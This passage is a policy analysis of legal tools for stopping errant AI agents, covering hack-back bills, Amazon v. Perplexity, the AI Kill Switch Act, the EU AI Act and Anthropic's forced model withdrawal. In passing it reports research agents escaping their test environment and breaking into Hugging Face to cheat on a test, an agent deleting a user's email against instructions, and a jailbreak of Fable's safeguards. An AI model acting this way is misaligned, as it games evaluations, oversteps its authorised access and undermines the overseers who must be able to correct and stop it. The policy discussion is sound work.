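Some members of Congress have wanted to allow this anyway. In October 2017 Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which would have given victims a defence against prosecution under the CFAA. The bill would have let a victim go outside its own network to identify an attacker, disrupt an attack in progress, or find and destroy its stolen files.

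Under the bill, the victim would have had to notify the FBI first, and could not have destroyed other people's data or recklessly injured anyone. Owners of computers harmed by mistake could still have sued. Graves reintroduced it in 2019, but neither version became law. In 2021 Senators Steve Daines and Sheldon Whitehouse proposed only that the Department of Homeland Security study the idea, and that bill failed too.

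Supporters argued that police can't respond to most attacks and that the law leaves companies defenceless once an attacker has their data. The first point is true, and fast-moving agents make it more important. But a company that notifies the FBI may still have identified the wrong attacker, and a right to sue does little to help a hospital whose server has gone down. Attackers could also route an attack through a rival's computers and leave the victim to disable them.

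Japan's parliament gave the state a similar power in May 2025, when it passed an active cyber defence law. The law lets police, and in more serious cases the armed forces, enter and disable servers used in an attack, including servers abroad. They normally need prior approval from an independent commission, though in urgent cases they can report to it afterwards. The law does not let private companies hack back. It also lets the government analyse some data about internet traffic that crosses Japan's borders, which should help it find the right server. The government planned to have the whole law in force by 2027.

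The Japanese law deals better with urgent attacks than a system that always requires a warrant, because officials can sometimes act before getting approval. Its weakness is that servers abroad are subject to another country's law. That country may regard the operation as an attack even if a Japanese commission has approved it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Website owners have also asked whether computer crime law can help them keep AI agents off their sites. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon did not want the assistant in its store and set up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. According to Amazon's complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity released a version of Comet within 24 hours that evaded the barrier.

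Amazon sued Perplexity in November. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial, that would have barred Perplexity's AI shopping assistant from Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon's refusal mattered more than its customers' permission. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western United States, put the injunction on hold before it took effect. The court cancelled the injunction on 4 August.

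The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the customer's own machine. The assistant sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The court therefore concluded that the customer accesses Amazon with the assistant's help and that Perplexity does not. It rejected the idea that the assistant could be the one gaining access, because the law applies to people and the assistant is "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

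The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for using an agent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* says the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject that reading.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused on 10 September.

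The case then continued in the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon says Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company told the judges. This could be important if the statement was about how Comet communicates with Amazon, because the ruling depended on that.

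The decision is narrow. It doesn't stop Amazon from blocking agents on its own site, and Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, a day before filing the new complaint. The court also left Amazon free to set terms for its customers and did not rule on other legal claims. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) warns that the outcome could differ for an agent whose maker's servers connect directly to the website.

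In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman says that if any site could make its terms legally binding on visitors, people could face serious liability for using an ordinary website in a way its owner had forbidden. But he also says that website owners need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors, and that they will probably claim more of it than they need.

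The court's reasoning also raises a problem with errant agents, which the court did not have to consider. The relevant part of the CFAA covers people who intentionally gain access. If an agent breaks into a company's computers against its user's wishes, the user did not intend the break-in, the maker may not have "accessed" anything, and the agent isn't a person, so possibly nobody has committed the crime. But a victim who breaks into the user's computer to stop the agent is a person acting intentionally. The law could then be harder on the victim than on anyone responsible for the attack. This problem doesn't arise with a scam agent, because its operator intends the harm.

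### Should AI agents have a drone-style exception?

The drone rules offer a template for letting trained officials access a computer to stop an errant agent, but only some of the rules' conditions would apply to agents.

| Question | Rule for local police and drones | Difficulty with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act? | Certified police and prison officers | The computer may be in another country |
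| On what threat? | A credible threat, judged on all the circumstances | Officers may have only the victim's account of the attack |
| With what equipment? | Approved types and products | Each server may require a different method |
| After how much notice? | 30 days, or a standing plan | Only a standing plan would be fast enough |
| With what report? | Within 48 hours | Little, since logs would make this easier |

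The best argument for an exception is that officials with standing authority could act within hours, without waiting for a new warrant. Congress has shown with drones that it can attach detailed conditions to such a power. An exception would also make clear who may act, so officials would not have to work out during an attack which criminal laws they might be breaking.

The main argument against it is that a drone is easier to identify as the source of a threat than an agent is. An officer can usually see the drone, and bringing it down affects a small area. An agent's traffic may pass through several innocent companies, and the officer sees only the last one. Even a visible target can be misidentified, as when the border agency's laser crew at El Paso apparently fired at a party balloon.

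Entering a computer without the owner's help also usually means exploiting a flaw in its software. Unlike radio jamming, a standing programme of this kind would give the government a reason to keep such flaws secret instead of having them fixed, which would leave everyone else's computers exposed.

An exception would mainly help stop agents running on private hardware, which hosts and model makers can't cut off and which are the hardest to locate. It may therefore be worth having for trained officials with a judge on call, but extending it to private victims would repeat the weaknesses of the hack-back bills.

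Lawmakers could probably stop more agents with a more modest change that protects hosts from lawsuits when they briefly suspend an agent in good faith after a credible report. Without that protection, a host that suspends a customer because of a stranger's complaint risks a lawsuit if the complaint is false, but risks little by waiting. To qualify, the host would have to tell the customer at once and restore the service if the report proved wrong.

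## Government orders to AI developers: laws, one case and exercises

A government can stop an AI agent without breaking into anyone's computer by ordering the company that supplies the agent's model to cut off access. If the company refuses, the government can fine it.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026. It would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

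- The company operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices, or a product that contains such a system.
- It offers the system to others, for instance as an online service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law and update the definitions every year.

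Each company would have to keep the ability to stop the model from producing output, end users' access to it, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Suspending the account is usually the best way to stop one errant agent, since it leaves other customers' agents running. CISA would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving services that depend on it to an earlier version.

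The bill sets no time limit for a shutdown, whereas California gives robotaxi companies two minutes to direct their cars out of a closed area. The bill doesn't require drills, so a company might first discover a fault in its shutdown procedure during an emergency. It also doesn't explain how a company should check that an order is genuine. CISA's rules could perhaps fill these gaps.

### When the government could give an order

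The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of four things had happened:

- The system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
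- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The loss-of-control item is broad, and it might cover the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email against her instructions, although few people would want to shut down a whole model over that. The main protection against overreaction is that the Secretary's order has to be proportionate to the incident.

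The emergency power is also narrower than some supporters suggest, because it requires an incident that has already occurred. A credible warning would not be enough. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

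Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were active there for about 58 hours, so the department might well learn of a similar attack only after it was over, unless the victim reported it sooner.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's files and activity records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials would then check that it had, for example by inspecting the site. The check would be useful even with an honest company, because the company could overlook a running version of the model. OpenAI needed ten days to find every running version of its research model.

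The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Suspending the order during an appeal would let a company keep a dangerous system running just by filing one. Without a suspension, though, a mistaken order could last a week before anyone had to answer the company, and the answer would come from the department that made the mistake.

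Breaking the bill's rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that only just meets the revenue condition earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine would soon ruin it. A company that earns $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it could afford to pay and carry on. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take such a company to court, and a judge's order would probably be harder to ignore than the fine.

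### Laboratory tests and open-weight models

The sponsors present the attack on Hugging Face as one of two incidents the bill addresses, but its definitions probably don't cover the attack.

An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Under the bill, it must take place in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had left theirs, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion no longer applied. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to cheat on a test that was still running, so the exclusion might still apply.

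The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released. The breach also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which the bill might cover if OpenAI was offering it to customers at the time.

The sponsors' draft dates from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so they probably did not write the exclusion with this case in mind. The exclusion was still in the bill they introduced ten days later. They could fix this by making the exclusion end as soon as a test affects a computer the developer doesn't control.

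When an agent's operator downloads an open-weight model, the company that published it may not be covered at all, because it is unclear whether offering a download is similar enough to running an online service. If the company is covered, a rule requiring it to be able to shut down every copy would amount to a ban on publishing the model's files.

The operator isn't covered either if the agent runs on private hardware and nobody else has access to the model. A company that rents out the same model from its own servers could be covered, but only if it earns $500 million a year from the model. The bill would not require smaller hosts to keep any means of stopping the agents they serve. CISA could consider how developers release their models when it updates the definitions.

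### The case for the bill and against it

The best argument for the bill is that the ability to stop a system has to exist before anyone needs it. The sponsors say no federal law currently requires developers to keep that ability. Voters seem to like the idea. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. But the question mentions a benefit, and the result may depend on whether the pollsters also mentioned drawbacks.

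Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, argues that developers who can stop their agents will be able to sell them for more important work. This is plausible, since a bank would probably prefer an agent it can halt. But this is a stronger argument for controls that customers can use than for an emergency government power.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that shutdown orders would interrupt businesses that rely on the models. The ability to suspend single accounts would reduce this disruption only if the department ordered suspensions instead of a full shutdown.

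Some critics also distrust the government's motives. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* (Charles, 2026) carried a headline warning that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". This exaggerates, because the Secretary must identify an incident, consult two other officials and report to Congress. But the Secretary also decides whether an incident has occurred, and the definition of loss of control is broad enough to allow a bad-faith decision.

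In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Brett Guthrie, the senior Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Hashim and Irwin predicted that none of the Democratic AI proposals they listed would pass this year. They did not list Lieu's bill, but it has to pass in the same busy weeks. If it fails, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would then be in a better position to promote it, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will hold the majority from January.

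### The European power and the rival American bills

Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This is formally a request, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, 3% is $600 million, which equals 30 days of the largest fine under Lieu's bill.

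The Commission doesn't have to wait for deaths or a set amount of damage, but the procedure suits a dangerous product better than an attack in progress. Officials may start with a formal dialogue with the provider, and Article 93 sets no emergency timetable. The AI Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it leaves much the same gap for agents in a laboratory as the American bill does. Withdrawing an open-weight model can end its official distribution in Europe, but existing copies keep working.

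In the United States, several other bills would create similar powers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Measure | Who decides | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Slowdown or shutdown after an incident | In a House committee |
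| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | Blocked release and emergency halts | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department regulator | No release without approval | Proposed in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department regulator | Blocking of dangerous models | Revised version announced |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | In force |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most about the laboratory problem, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, which would give them a financial reason to answer a victim's call. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

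The MONITOR Act relies on approval before release, which could keep a dangerous model off the market. But an approved model can still power an errant agent, and approval provides no way to stop one.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on the same day as Lieu's bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Policy Gradients reported that the original included a power to suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, so it could have applied to a model still in the laboratory. The original would also have barred states from adding certain new duties for developers. Trahan's revised version would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal law does. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive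 of the three bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

### How Anthropic withdrew two models in one evening

The United States has already used a law written for exports to make a developer withdraw its models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos was available only to a few trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

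At 5:21 pm that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern.

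*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were off late that evening and that Anthropic's other models were unaffected.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could write the same code.

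On 26 June the department let approved American organisations use Mythos again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved users "at any time". The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also flags harmless coding requests more often, which still causes minor interruptions for some customers.

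### What the order stopped and what it did not

The case is strong evidence that a government can take a hosted model offline worldwide within hours if the developer is willing to obey. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied, so the case is much weaker evidence about a company that fights back. It provides no evidence about an agent that resists, since no agent had misbehaved.

Although the company cooperated, the order stopped only two models. If an agent had been misusing Fable, its operator could have switched to another model capable of the same work. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that this made the restriction hard to sustain. An order against one developer is most useful when no other available model can do what that developer's model can.

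The side effects were large because Anthropic could not sort its users as the order required. However precisely a government writes an order, a company can carry it out only as precisely as its controls allow. Suppose a million agents run on a model and 100 of them are errant. A company that can suspend single accounts can stop only those 100, while one that can only switch off the model also stops the 999,900 harmless agents. The duty to keep account-level controls may therefore be the most valuable part of Lieu's bill.

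Many of the people affected did not use Claude directly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to look for the models inside their sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents, including any that automatically switch to the newest model. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes a warning that such restrictions could seriously affect hospitals, energy providers and banks in Europe and Britain. The models had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on them. A similar order against a model in use for a year would do much more damage.

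Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, and on the public evidence it was probably a false stop. Most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome. But if much weaker models could do what the Amazon researchers made Fable do, withdrawing Fable protected very little. The government may reasonably have wanted time to check this, but that would have justified a pause of a few days better than the 18 days the models were offline.

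The way the order was issued made a mistake more likely. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the department had not put the order through an interagency review and did not have to. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the lack of formal testing or agreed thresholds, and pointed out that the government's existing dispute with Anthropic made its motive hard to judge. Outsiders couldn't read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

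The legal basis is also uncertain. The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. According to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, the law is unsettled on whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called the order a significant new application of these powers in a letter. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic did not contest the order in court while it was in force, so the next company to receive such a letter has no ruling to rely on.

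Lieu's office says the department had to use an export law "awkwardly" and offers the bill as the remedy, but the bill would probably not have authorized the June order. Fable had not killed anyone, resisted a shutdown or hidden anything, and the concern came from researchers testing it. To act on the same evidence, officials would still have had to use export controls.

Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process. The executive branch has since moved towards deciding which models companies may release, but without such a law. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice and notes that the administration had not published its framework by October. Without a published framework, developers can't easily prepare for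 an order because they don't know what would prompt one.

### Agents that no company controls

An order to a developer achieves little once an agent runs on copies of a model that the developer can't switch off. The White House's framework takes a hands-off approach to open-weight models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It depends on voluntary cooperation, and Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only if they apply to the right chokepoints.

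RAND, an American research organisation, has explored what a government might do if no developer could stop the agents. In its *Infinite Potential* exercises, it ran four sessions of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which rogue agents launch a global attack. Participants found it difficult to decide how to respond because they were unsure who or what was behind the attack, and a threat of retaliation might deter a hostile state but not an agent acting on its own.

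RAND concluded that governments need to be able to analyse such an attack quickly, keep essential infrastructure running, and prepare plans and contacts in advance. The Hugging Face attack shows why quick analysis matters, since two cooperating companies took until 20 July to work out whose agents were responsible. Four runs of one invented scenario can't show how likely such an attack is or whether a particular response would work, but exercises are better at revealing decisions that officials have not prepared for.

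*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a separate RAND paper from November 2025, considered last resorts against an uncontrolled AI system that had spread around the world, including shutting down the global internet and releasing other AI programs to fight the system. It concluded that existing options might well be inadequate and could cause enormous harm. The Welchia worm, which disrupted the US Navy's network while removing another worm, is a small precedent for releasing one program to fight another.

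These last resorts would shut down hospitals, banks and power companies along with the errant system, and a government would have to choose them while still unsure what the threat was. A mistaken shutdown on that scale could do more harm than the attack. Governments therefore have good reason to focus on earlier and narrower measures, such as requiring hosts of every size to be able to suspend a single account and to answer an official's call at night.
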